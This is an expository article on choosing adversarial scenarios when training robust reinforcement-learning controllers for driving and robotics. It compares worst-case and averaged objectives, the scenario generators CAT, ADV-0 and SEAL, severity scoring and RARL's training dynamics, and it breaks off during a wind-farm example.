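# Selecting Adversarial Scenarios When Training Robust Controllers

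## Adversarial training of controllers and the choice of scenarios

Adversarial training prepares a controller, the software that steers a robot, vehicle or other machine, for conditions in which it would otherwise fail. In simulation, an automatic procedure called the adversary searches for conditions in which the current version of the controller does badly. The controller then trains on some of them, and the search starts again. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists self-driving cars, robots, power grids and network defence among the applications. The search usually finds many bad cases of differing severity, so the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule is to always take the worst case, but this reduces the variety of cases used in training.

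### A car and a cut-in

A controller, or policy, is a function that turns observations into control actions. In modern work it is usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. For example, a controller driving a car on a motorway might receive the car's speed, its position in the lane and the movements of nearby traffic ten times a second, and output a steering angle and an acceleration each time. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second when another car cuts in 12 metres ahead at 24 metres per second. If neither changes speed, they will collide in two seconds.

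One run of this situation, from its start to a crash or a time limit, is an episode. The scenario is everything outside the controller that stays fixed or follows a script during the episode, such as the other car's path or the grip of the road. The return, written J, is the total reward the controller collects in the episode. (Many methods also shrink later rewards slightly, a refinement the example can do without.)

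Suppose a driving controller earns one point for every ten metres of progress and loses fifty for a collision, in an episode that lasts at most twenty seconds. On an empty road, it earns 60 points. If there is a slower car ahead and the controller brakes smoothly and follows it, it earns about 49. If it hits the car after two seconds, it has earned 6 points, loses 50 and ends the episode with −44. Real reward functions have more terms but much the same structure. For example, ADV-0, a driving method from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), rewards progress along the route and keeping up speed, and heavily penalises collisions and leaving the road.

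A simulator computes what happens after each action. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which popularized learned adversaries under the name RARL, gives the usual reasons for training in one: real-world practice is expensive, dangerous and slow. But a simulator's physics never quite match the world's, and a controller that depends on one exact value of friction may fail on a real road. One reason to make a controller robust to a range of simulated conditions is to protect against that mismatch.

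### Why ordinary data teach so little about danger

Controllers can be trained on recorded traffic, but little of it is dangerous. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, put the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), or about one death every 91 million miles. Aggressive cut-ins are far more common than deaths, yet even they appear in driving logs with "negligible frequency", according to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*.

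Collecting more of the same data is an inefficient way to improve training when dangerous examples are rare, as *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) shows mathematically. At each training step, the learning algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters, by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the examples are dangerous, and the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Each ordinary example still adds random noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is therefore at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the algorithm set the ordinary examples' contributions to zero. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times larger. Because variance is inversely proportional to batch size, the batch would have to grow by the same factor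 to compensate.

The factor 1/ρ depends on the assumption that the size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the example is dangerous. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are still random, so the figure of a million is stylised. The weaker result, that ordinary examples never reduce the variance, does not need the assumption. As a controller becomes safer, it also gets into trouble less often, and so produces fewer of the examples it needs to improve further.

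Keeping only the crashes would not solve the problem either. Liu and Feng point out in their 2022 preprint of the same article that the training set also needs near misses, in which the car escaped. Without them, the algorithm has no examples of how to avoid the penalty for crashing.

### The worst case and the average

In a simulator nobody has to wait 91 million miles. The designer can put a cut-in into every episode, and must then say what counts as doing well across all the possible cut-ins. The usual objective in adversarial training is the max-min:

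max over π of [ min over s in S of J(π, s) ]

Here π is the controller, S is the set of allowed scenarios, and J(π, s) is the expected return of π in scenario s. The inner part finds the scenario in which a given controller does worst, and the outer part looks for the controller whose worst result is highest.

The choice of S strongly affects the trained controller. ADV-0 restricts S to physically plausible behaviour by other road users. Schott and colleagues explain that without such a limit, a controller that must do equally well in every conceivable environment ends up giving every action the same probability.

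Domain randomisation, the main alternative, has no adversary. The designer picks a range for each uncertain quantity, the simulator draws fresh values at random for each episode, and training maximises the average:

max over π of [ average of J(π, s) over s drawn from P ]

P is a fixed probability distribution, most often uniform over the range. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) is an early example from robotics. Its simulator varied friction, mass, table height and other quantities while a robot arm learned to push a puck to a target. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually first build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it, so that random variation around it might include the real system.

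The two objectives can select different controllers. Suppose 99 per cent of the draws from P are an empty road and 1 per cent are a sharp cut-in on a wet surface. A bold controller scores 60 on the empty road but crashes in the cut-in, scoring −44. A cautious one drives more slowly and keeps its distance, scoring 54 and 45. Domain randomisation selects the bold controller because its average is about 59.0, against about 53.9 for the cautious one. The max-min objective selects the cautious controller because its worst score is 45, against −44 for the bold one. The cautious controller would have the higher average only if the wet cut-in made up more than about 6.3 per cent of the draws.

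Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) saw something like this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* when they trained a simulated two-legged runner, Half-Cheetah, with random mass and friction (domain randomisation). The resulting controller did well at low friction and badly elsewhere. Its average return over the range it had trained on was 3,864, against 5,659 for a controller trained with no variation. The researchers suspect the averaging objective, but the optimisation must also have gone wrong, as they acknowledge, because a controller that maximised average return over that range could not have a lower average than another. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation was the most robust of the methods they compared.

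In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found in their experiments that uniform sampling could produce poor controllers with erratic results. Training more often on the most informative variations within the same ranges gave controllers that generalised better. How often training samples each part of a range therefore matters, as well as the range itself.

### One round of training

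Many adversarial methods control those visits through a loop of four steps.

1. Propose. The adversary produces a candidate pool of K scenarios, for instance K different paths for the car that cuts in.
2. Score. The training program estimates how the current controller would fare in each candidate. The usual score is severity, the negative of the return.
3. Select. A selection rule turns the scores into a choice, or into a probability for each candidate from which the program draws.
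4. Update. The controller drives the selected scenario in the simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to raise the return.

The loop then repeats. The scenarios have to be scored again because the controller has changed and may now easily handle one in which it failed badly last round. In some methods, the adversary also learns between rounds.

The update raises the return on whatever the selection step delivers. If the rule gives candidate k the probability q_k, then over many draws the update follows the gradient of

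q_1 J(π, s_1) + q_2 J(π, s_2) + … + q_K J(π, s_K)

This is an average, as in domain randomisation, but the selection rule sets the weights and can change them every round, so it determines the distribution of scenarios the controller learns from.

Hard selection always trains on the most severe candidate, giving it all the weight. It is the natural way to pursue the max-min objective, because raising the return on the worst candidate raises the pool's minimum return as long as that candidate remains the worst. Uniform sampling is the opposite extreme and gives each of the K candidates a weight of 1/K. If the candidates are drawn at random from a fixed range, uniform sampling is domain randomisation, and scoring the candidates is unnecessary.

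In the motorway example, suppose the adversary proposes 32 candidates a round, each with a 1 per cent chance of being the wet cut-in. Under uniform sampling, the controller meets the wet cut-in in 1 per cent of its episodes. Under hard selection, it does so whenever the pool contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99³², or 27.5 per cent, well above the 6.3 per cent at which caution becomes worthwhile. The simulator, the proposals and the learning algorithm are the same in both cases, so the selection rule alone changes which of the two controllers training favours.

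Hard selection finds the worst of 32 candidates, but this may not be the worst scenario in S, because no selection rule can select a scenario that the adversary never proposes.

Other rules fall between the two ends, favouring severe candidates without excluding the rest. Softmax selection draws candidates with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), and varying the temperature τ moves it along the whole scale. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) applies exponential weights of this kind to a collection of simulated dynamics, so that training concentrates on those the controller currently handles worst.

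### Three ways to test the result

Researchers use three scores to evaluate a trained controller, and a claim of robustness means something different under each. The controller's return against the adversary it trained with is the easiest to obtain when training ends, but also the least informative.

The ordinary test measures return without an adversary, using recorded traffic for a car or undisturbed walking for a robot. It shows how much ordinary performance the controller lost in becoming robust. For example, a car that avoids every collision by driving very slowly on the motorway will score badly.

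The training-adversary test measures the controller's return against adversaries it was trained against. In the fresh-adversary test, the experimenter freezes the finished controller, trains a new adversary from scratch to lower its return, and measures how low the return goes.

A high return on the training-adversary test proves little about the worst case, which is the minimum return over all allowed adversaries. The return against any one adversary is at least that minimum, but we can't tell from the score how far above it lies. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that "looking at just the reward is deceptive", since a controller may have scored well only because its adversary was weak or because it had learned the habits of one particular opponent. They checked for this by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. Controllers trained against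 a single adversary did well against their own and extremely badly against those from other runs.

An experiment in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) includes all three tests. In a simulated game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it, so the blocker's behaviour serves as the scenario. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial blocker that won 87 per cent of games against a fixed runner without ever standing up. They then retrained the runner against this blocker, whose share of wins fell to around 10 per cent. The retrained runner therefore did well on the training-adversary test, but it failed the ordinary test because it had forgotten how to play against a normal blocker. A second version, which practised against both kinds of blocker, lost 57 per cent of its games to the normal one, compared with 48 per cent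 for the original runner. For the remaining test, Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, using a different tactic of lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

The same pattern appears outside games between two robots. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, ran the ordinary and fresh-adversary tests on Half-Cheetah, repeating the attack with ten random seeds. A controller trained by RARL had a normalised return of 0.72 undisturbed and 0.76 with random noise added to its actions, but only 0.19 against a fresh adversary. A controller that had never trained with an adversary scored 0.16 under the same attack, which is indistinguishable from 0.19 given the spread between runs. Here adversarial training gave resistance to noise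 but almost no improvement in the worst case.

Some studies, including *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, test the controller against adversaries built by other methods. These adversaries are unfamiliar to the controller, so the test is harder to pass with responses memorized in training, but they are not fitted to its specific weaknesses.

The fresh-adversary test has become common; *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), for example, uses it for its final scores. This test too gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because the new adversary may have trained badly. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that the attacker settings that work best against one controller do not carry over to another, so a study that tries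 only a few settings can overstate robustness. Its evaluation uses 6 to 14 times as many attacker configurations as earlier work. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) instead measures how long a new attacker must train before it beats the controller. In a simple game of laser tag, attackers needed, on average, fewer than 15 million time steps of training to beat controllers that had trained for 25 million against copies of themselves.

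## Generating candidate scenarios and scoring their severity

A selection rule picks training scenarios from a pool of candidates based on their severity scores, so any fault in the pool or the scores affects training. Candidates usually come from the simulator's physical settings, from a learned adversary that disturbs the controller, or from a model of how real road users move.

### Physical parameters and broken joints

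The simplest candidate scenario is a setting of the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction. Domain randomisation already draws these from fixed ranges, so a designer can draw a pool of 32 combinations from the same ranges, run the controller in each and compare the returns. The pool can only include scenarios within the ranges the designer chose.

Faults are harder to list because they combine. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve through 180 degrees while one or two of its nine joints were stuck at random angles. Each set of broken joints is a candidate, and the number of possible sets doubles with every joint the robot has, so their program searches greedily. It breaks each joint separately, measures how well the controller does, and keeps the most damaging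 break. With that joint still broken, it tries each of the others as the second, and continues until it reaches a set number of broken joints. Finding a bad pair among nine joints takes 17 trials, compared with 36 to test every pair, and finding a bad set of four among twelve takes 42, compared with 495 to test every set.

The greedy search can miss the worst set of joints to break. If two joints can compensate for each other, breaking either one alone does little harm, so the search may pass over both even though breaking them together would be disastrous. Yang and colleagues accept this because they only need a case that is hard enough, and they report that searching the whole space gained little. They also had to give the controller the list of broken joints as an input, because without it training never produced a controller that could do the task.

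The trained hand also coped with random noise on its motor commands, which it had not encountered in training. With this noise, the real robot succeeded in 77 per cent of 30 attempts, compared with 10 per cent for a controller trained on an intact hand. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the second controller had trouble on the real robot even with nothing broken.

### Disturbances from a learned adversary

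In RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary is a second neural network that applies forces to the simulated body at each time step. Reinforcement learning trains it to lower the controller's return. It can learn timing, such as pushing a walking robot while one foot is off the ground. Yang and colleagues considered using a similar network to choose which joints break, but decided against it. Joints break once, before the episode starts, so choosing them is a single decision, whereas reinforcement learning is built for sequences of decisions. The network would also have had too many sets of joints to choose from.

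A single learned adversary gives the designer nothing to select from, because training has already pushed it towards whatever most degrades the current controller's performance. To build a pool of candidates, the designer must train several adversaries, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, or save copies of one from different stages of training.

Scenarios must also be plausible, but an adversary rewarded only for the controller's failure has no incentive to generate realistic disturbances. The designer can cap the size of a push, but no such simple limit exists for another driver's behaviour, so driving research tends to start from recorded traffic.

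### CAT: rewriting recorded traffic

The driving method *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a traffic model both to propose paths for another car and to rate how plausible they are. The paper uses 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. CAT keeps the first second of each scene as recorded and rewrites the other eight for one vehicle, the opponent. It searches for the path the opponent would most probably have taken if the scene had ended in a crash.

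Crashes are too rare in the data to answer this directly, so CAT breaks the probability into parts that are easier to estimate. Write X for the map and the first second of traffic, o for the opponent's later path and c for the path of the controlled car. Bayes' rule gives

P(c, o | crash, X) ∝ P(o | X) × P(c | o, X) × P(crash | c, o)

P(o | X) is the probability of the opponent's path in normal traffic, which existing motion-prediction networks supply. P(c | o, X) is the probability of the controlled car's path in response. P(crash | c, o) is a geometric check of whether the cars touch when they follow those two paths. The formula assumes that the controlled car reacts to the opponent but the opponent never reacts to the controlled car.

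A round of CAT runs as follows.

1. The program draws a recorded scene at random and fetches the last five paths the controller drove in it.
2. DenseTNT, a network trained to predict traffic, takes the first second of the scene and returns 32 possible paths for the opponent, each with a probability.
3. The program lays each of the 32 paths over each of the five stored ones and finds the first time step k at which the outlines of the two cars overlap. The pair scores 0.99^k, or zero if they never overlap. The discount allows for predictions becoming less reliable further ahead.
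4. For each opponent path, the program adds up its five pair scores, weighting each by how likely the controller was to drive that stored path, and multiplies the sum by the opponent path's own probability.
5. The highest-scoring path goes into the simulator. The controller drives against it and learns from the result, and its new path joins the stored ones.

Suppose the five stored paths carry equal weight and each second has ten time steps. Opponent path A has probability 0.10 and hits two of the five after two seconds, so it scores 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.99²⁰, or 0.033. Path B has probability 0.02 and hits all five after five seconds, so it scores 0.02 × 1 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.012. CAT picks A, although B is more likely to cause a crash if the opponent takes it. This is hard selection because CAT always picks the highest-scoring candidate, but the score combines danger with plausibility.

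P(c | o, X) should describe how the controller would respond to this particular opponent, but CAT substitutes stored paths from the controller's earlier visits. In 100 test scenes, the resulting attacks still caused crashes in 86 per cent of runs against a rule-based driver and 69 per cent against a driver trained by reinforcement learning. With only one stored path instead of five, the figures fell to 71 and 62 per cent. STRIVE, an earlier method that optimises the traffic separately for each scene, reached 82 and 66 per cent but needed about 153 seconds a scene, against 3.3 for CAT. That makes STRIVE of little use in a training loop that runs thousands of episodes.

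Scoring scenarios against the current controller during training also reduced crashes. Zhang and colleagues trained one set of controllers with the full loop and another against attacks prepared in advance, which were aimed at the path the human driver took in the recording. On unaltered recorded traffic, the controllers trained with the full loop crashed in 13 per cent of test scenes, compared with 17 per cent for those trained on prepared attacks and 20 per cent for those trained with no adversary. On scenes that CAT generated against each controller, the rates were 28, 37 and 43 per cent. The result on recorded traffic is more informative, because the controllers trained in the loop had already faced CAT's adversary in training.

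Drawing the opponent's path from a traffic model, as CAT does, keeps it closer to real driving. In *SEAL*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2025) compared CAT with GOOSE, a learned adversary that repeatedly adjusts another car's path until it causes a collision. They measured how far the opponents' turning, acceleration and road-keeping departed from those of the recorded drivers. The average distance was 0.40 for GOOSE and 0.17 for CAT, compared with 0.06 for recorded traffic replayed in the same simulator.

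### What the pool leaves out

CAT's opponents are all vehicles, and only one attacks at a time. Zhang and colleagues list the absence of pedestrians and cyclists as a limitation. If a controller brakes too late for a child stepping off the kerb, training will never expose that failure, whichever of the 32 paths the rule selects.

Rare events within the model's range are nearly as hard to generate. If DenseTNT assigns a manoeuvre a probability of one in a thousand, a pool of 32 will contain it about 3 per cent of the time. The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because the controller learns to handle the common attacks and its remaining weaknesses lie among paths the traffic model seldom generates.

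ADV-0, which uses the same network and pool size, addresses this by retraining the traffic model as the controller improves. It pairs candidates from the same scene whose paths are clearly separated on the road and whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points, then makes the more damaging path in each pair more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that rare kinds of movement made up 25 per cent of the retrained model's output, compared with 14 per cent when ADV-0 only selected from the original model. The share of scenarios that came within 0.4 seconds of a collision rose from 54 to 69 per cent. Retraining only changes how likely the model is to generate things it can already generate, so it still cannot add a pedestrian.

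### Scoring by collisions or by the whole return

CAT scores candidates by collisions alone. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a proof that minimising the controller's return is equivalent to maximising the probability of a collision. The proof assumes that the controller always heads for its destination and that only a collision can stop it from earning the full reward for arriving. A half-trained controller satisfies neither assumption, because it may stall at a junction or swerve off the road to avoid the other car.

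Stoler and colleagues object that collision-only scoring overlooks opponents who force the controlled car to brake hard or swerve. Their method, SEAL, adds two scores together:

closeness = exp(−d/8)

deviation = 1 − exp(−D/8)

Here d is the smallest distance in metres between the two cars during the run. D measures how far the controlled car departed from its path in the previous run, summed over all time steps. Closeness is 0.37 when d is 8 metres and 0.78 when d is 2 metres. A neural network predicts the sum for each candidate, so the simulator does not have to run every candidate.

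Their experiments also suggest that scoring scenarios only by collisions may teach a driver to avoid crashes by leaving the road. They tested CAT-trained drivers in five settings, three with generated attacks and two with unaltered recordings. Compared with drivers trained without an adversary, the CAT-trained drivers crashed less in four settings and equally often in the fifth, but they left the road more often in all five. On ordinary recorded scenes, crashes fell from 21 to 15 per cent while departures from the road rose from 28 to 36 per cent. The CAT-trained drivers reached the destination more often in only one setting. These results don't prove that the scoring caused the difference, since CAT's opponents also drive more aggressively than real ones, and SEAL changes how the opponent drives as well as how the program scores it.

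ADV-0 scores candidates by the controller's whole return. The argument is that the adversary should attack whatever the controller is training to improve, including progress and staying on the road. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares four ways of picking one attack from 32 candidates:

| How the attack was chosen | Controller's return | Crashes | Other failures |
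|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| By collisions only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| By ADV-0's estimate of the return | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| By the exact return | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

Collision-only scoring found the most crashes, but it found other failures hardly more often than random selection did. Scoring by return found a few fewer crashes but nearly three times as many other failures.

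The return is incomplete too, because it includes only what the designer put into the reward. ADV-0's reward, for example, has no term for hard braking. An emergency stop that narrowly avoids an accident therefore lowers the return only slightly, through lost progress, and seems almost harmless, although SEAL's deviation score would register it.

A single total can also misrank failures, scoring a traffic jam as more severe than a crash. In the motorway example from the previous section, a car that drives at full speed for 19 seconds and then crashes earns 57 points and loses 50, leaving 7. A car stuck behind a queue at 2 metres per second for the whole 20 seconds earns 4. The traffic jam has the lower return, so hard selection would choose it for training. The same can happen under ADV-0's reward, where a crash subtracts 10 points and a trained driver in unaltered traffic earns about 52.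 A heavier collision penalty would correct the order, but it would also change what the controller learns.

Both kinds of score can favour opponents that drive unrealistically. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, criticise CAT and their own earlier SEAL for this. They extracted the paths of 385 road users from surveillance videos of real accidents, trained a network to recognise unsafe behaviour, and scored candidates by their similarity to that behaviour. Using this score in two existing methods, in place of their own, raised the trained drivers' success rate by an average of 9.2 per cent over seven test settings. The gain suggests that it helps to account for plausibility in the score as well as in the model that proposes the paths.

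### Estimating the return cheaply

Exact scoring by return is expensive: the simulator would have to run 32 episodes in full to choose one for training. ADV-0 avoids this in much the same way as CAT, by comparing each candidate with the last five paths the controller drove in that scene. If the scene is new, the controller first drives it once in the recorded traffic. The estimate for a candidate s is

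Ĵ(s) = [R(c₁, s) + R(c₂, s) + … + R(c₅, s)] / 5

where R(c, s) is the reward the car would have collected by driving stored path c while the opponent drove s. The program follows the stored path step by step and adds a point for each metre of progress. It stops with 10 points off if the cars' outlines overlap or the car strays more than 10 metres from its lane, and with 10 points added if the car completes 95 per cent of the route. No physics is involved, so the program can score the whole pool at once.

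Suppose all five stored paths cover 50 metres and arrive, scoring 60 points each. If an opponent path hits two of them after 20 metres, those two score 10 points each, and the estimate is (2 × 10 + 3 × 60)/5, or 40. Any opponent path that misses all five scores 60, even if it looks dangerous, because the stored car does not react to it. Progress and road-keeping come from the stored path, so they are the same for every candidate until a collision cuts them short. ADV-0's estimate is therefore closer to a collision score than its name implies, with early collisions counting as worse. It still finds many other kinds of failure, probably because an opponent that blocks the car's usual line early on leaves a driver who does react few options besides stopping or leaving the road.

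To test the estimator, the researchers ran 12,800 full simulations on all 32 candidates in each of 20 unseen scenes, at four stages of training and with five random seeds. The rank correlation between estimated and exact returns was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The estimator correctly ordered 80 per cent of the candidate pairs whose exact returns differed by more than 5 points. Including closer pairs would have lowered that figure. A neural network trained to predict the return did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.71.

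Hard selection depends on which candidate is ranked first. The estimator ranked the true worst candidate first 61 per cent of the time and in its top four 84 per cent of the time. Most of its mistakes had little effect on the controller's return, which averaged 29.9 under the attacks it chose, compared with 27.6 under exact scoring and 43.2 under random choice. Relative to random choice, the estimator therefore achieved about 85 per cent of the reduction achieved by exact scoring.

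### When the scores are noisy

Picking the lowest of many noisy scores tends to make the chosen scenario look more severe than it is. Suppose all 32 candidates have a true return of 40, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ = 5. The lowest of the 32 errors averages about 2σ below zero, so the apparent worst candidate has an estimated return of about 30. Hard selection therefore overstates its severity by about ten points.

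Hard selection does no damage when the candidates are equal, because it then amounts to a random choice. It does damage when one candidate is worse than the rest and it picks another. If the worst candidate's true return is 5 points (one σ) lower than the others, hard selection picks it only 17 per cent of the time. This rises to 48 per cent at 10 points lower and 80 per cent at 15. A larger pool is more likely to contain a serious failure, but error is also more likely to determine which candidate is selected. Among 1,000 equal candidates, the apparent worst looks about 3.2σ worse than it is.

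Errors that persist from round to round do more harm than new ones. Suppose an opponent slowly crosses the controller's usual path in plain view. The real controller would brake, but its stored paths include no braking, so the estimator records a crash. Hard selection will keep choosing that opponent until paths that include braking replace the old ones. ADV-0 trains on 400 scenes, so each scene comes up about once every 400 episodes, and replacing all five of its stored paths takes about 2,000 episodes.

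Moderate noise in the estimates did little harm in ADV-0's experiments. Adding 10 per cent noise lowered the rank correlation from 0.77 to 0.73 and raised the trained drivers' crash rate from 24.0 to 24.3 per cent. The crash rate was 23.7 per cent with exact returns and 27.0 per cent with collision-only scores, so the choice of what to score mattered more than precision. However, ADV-0 used those scores to retrain the traffic model. It draws its training scenarios by softmax selection, which depends much less on a single score being right than a rule that always takes the top candidate.

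## Always training on the worst case, and how it fails

The argument for hard selection is that an exact solution of the max-min problem guarantees a minimum level of performance. Let π* be such a solution and v its return in the scenario where it does worst. Then

J(π*, s) ≥ v for every scenario s in S

The guarantee also covers every mixture of scenarios, because if every number is at least v, so is their average. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how often each scenario occurs. In the motorway example, the cautious driver averages at least 45 however common the wet cut-in is, while the bold driver's average could be anywhere from −44 to 60.

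The guarantee is useless if the controller later meets something outside S. It is also of little use if nobody has found the trained controller's true worst case, as is usual with neural networks.

### Searching for violations, then proving there are none

For small systems, a proof can follow the training. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, do this for a pendulum that must balance upright on a motor only just strong enough to hold it out horizontally. They train the controller together with a storage function V, which works like a measure of stored energy. Two conditions must hold at every state x with V(x) ≤ ρ, for every disturbance d up to a set size:

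V(next x) ≤ ρ

V(next x) − V(x) ≤ γ²|d|² − |e|²

Here e is the pendulum's deviation from its upright resting state. The first condition keeps the system inside the region. Summing the second condition over time shows that the total squared deviation is at most γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus the starting value of V.

Each scenario in this method is a single state and disturbance, so the search for bad scenarios can use calculus. The program combines the two conditions into one margin, φ, which is positive where both hold. In each round, the program does the following:

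1. It draws a batch of points uniformly at random.
2. From random starting points, it takes repeated steps in the direction that lowers φ fastest, and moves any point that leaves the allowed box back to its edge. This is projected gradient descent.
3. It stores the worst points it finds in a ranked buffer and draws a second batch from there.
4. It adjusts the controller and V to reduce the average violation in both batches, which carry equal weight. A smaller term rewards enlarging the region.

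Random points alone could miss a thin region where φ is negative, while the gradient search moves directly toward such regions. The method still gives the random batch half the weight, so it is not pure hard selection.

After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes a lower limit on φ across the whole region, dividing it into smaller pieces where necessary. If the limit is above zero everywhere, the conditions hold at every point, including those the search never visited. The certified region was 78 times larger than one from a standard method based on matrix inequalities. Most of that gain came from the verifier, which certified a region 51 times larger before any training. Training then enlarged the region by another 52 per cent, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the gradient search from the rest of the training. The job took 32 minutes, 26 of them for verification, for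 a pendulum with only two variables to check, angle and speed.

### RARL's alternating training

RARL has no formula for the margin, so its adversary has to learn by trial and error which disturbances do harm. Pinto and colleagues freeze the adversary and train the controller for a number of rounds to raise the return, then freeze the controller and train the adversary for a number of rounds to lower it. They repeat this cycle, typically 500 times. This training amounts to hard selection from a continuous range of disturbances.

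They trained 50 controllers for each robot from different random starts. Without any disturbance, the best RARL controller for Half-Cheetah scored 5,444, against 5,093 for the best one trained without an adversary. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the two were about level, with RARL at 3,590 and the other at 3,614. The RARL controllers also coped better with changes in mass and friction and with newly trained adversaries.

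Later tests of RARL gave weaker results. In the Half-Cheetah experiment by Dong and colleagues, controllers trained with RARL did hardly better against a new adversary than controllers trained with no adversary. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) reports that RARL controllers performed well under normal dynamics but became unstable under adversarial disturbances, while controllers with built-in stability guarantees remained stable. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL's original success was partly due to the choice of where the adversary could push, since Pinto and colleagues had picked the points on each robot's body by hand.

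Engineers still use this general kind of adversarial training. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a simulated aircraft with an adversarially trained controller strayed at most 8.0 metres from its path on average under adversarial changes to its dynamics, compared with 12.1 metres for an existing switched controller. That comparison can't show whether training on random changes would have worked equally well.

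### Cycling

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a single adversary with a robot that has to walk east while the wind blows from the north or the south. Suppose it can lean into a north wind, lean into a south wind or walk carefully, with these returns:

| | North wind | South wind | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk carefully | 6 | 6 | 6 |

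Careful walking is the max-min answer. Even tossing a coin before each walk to decide which way to lean would average only 5 in either wind.

Suppose the two sides train in turn, each until it finds its best response. The wind starts in the north, so the controller learns to lean north and earns 10. The adversary switches to a south wind, and the return drops to 0. The controller then learns to lean south, the adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats. The controller never learns to walk carefully, because careful walking earns only 6, while leaning into a fixed wind earns 10. Even a controller that starts out walking carefully will learn to lean in its next training phase, whichever wind the adversary picks. At the end of each of its training phases, the controller scores 10 against the current wind but would score 0 against the other.

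This failure comes from the training procedure, since careful walking is still the solution to the objective. A different procedure can find it while always training on the worst wind. The controller chooses among the three gaits at random, and training adjusts their probabilities a little at a time, picking the worst wind again after every adjustment. If the controller leans north slightly more often than south, the worst wind is from the south, and a few small corrections reverse the imbalance. The worst wind soon alternates between the two directions, so each makes up about half of the training. Against that mixture, leaning either way averages 5 and careful walking averages 6, so the probability of careful walking grows.

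Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result of this kind for linear systems, after showing that RARL's alternation can wreck even a very simple one. Their example has a single state x, the deviation from a target. The controller and the adversary each push in proportion to x, with strengths K and L, and every time step multiplies x by

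m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

The deviation decays to zero if m lies between −1 and 1. The controller tries to minimise the sum of x² and its own squared effort, minus 2.07 times the adversary's squared effort, a term that penalises the adversary for pushing. At the max-min solution, K is −5.50, L is 0.88 and m is 0.36.

A controller with K = −6.6 is safe against any disturbance in the model. The adversary's best response is L = −2.56, which gives m = −0.65, so the system is still stable. If the adversary is then frozen while the controller trains, the cost of each time step is (K² − 12.6)x², which is negative once K rises above about −3.5. The controller can therefore lower its cost by weakening its control and letting x grow, because the frozen adversary's disturbance grows in proportion to x and the penalty on that disturbance is subtracted from the controller's cost. As K approaches −2.92,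 m approaches 1 and the cost falls without limit. Each training step improves the score against the frozen adversary, but the system ends up unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar found that this happened whatever the step size, if the controller's training phase went on long enough.

Their remedy is to recompute the adversary's exact best response after every step of the controller. They prove that, if the steps are small enough, this converges to the max-min solution and keeps the controller robustly stable throughout. However, the controller must already be robustly stable when training starts. A controller with K at −4.6 is stable when nothing disturbs it, but the adversary can raise its cost without limit, so there is no worst case to compute. The proof also relies on a property of these linear problems, that training can settle only at the solution. We can't expect this to hold for a neural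 network controlling a legged robot.

A wind farm gives a recent example of training that would not settle. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, simulated two turbines, one downwind of the other. Turning the front turbine slightly out of the wind steers its wake away from the one behind and can raise the total power. The adversary falsified the sensor readings, by up to 10 degrees for wind direction and 4 metres per second for wind speed. The reward was the percentage gain in power over a farm that never steers its wakes. They compared three ways of training:

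- In the Arms Race, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary, and each new adversary against the latest controller.
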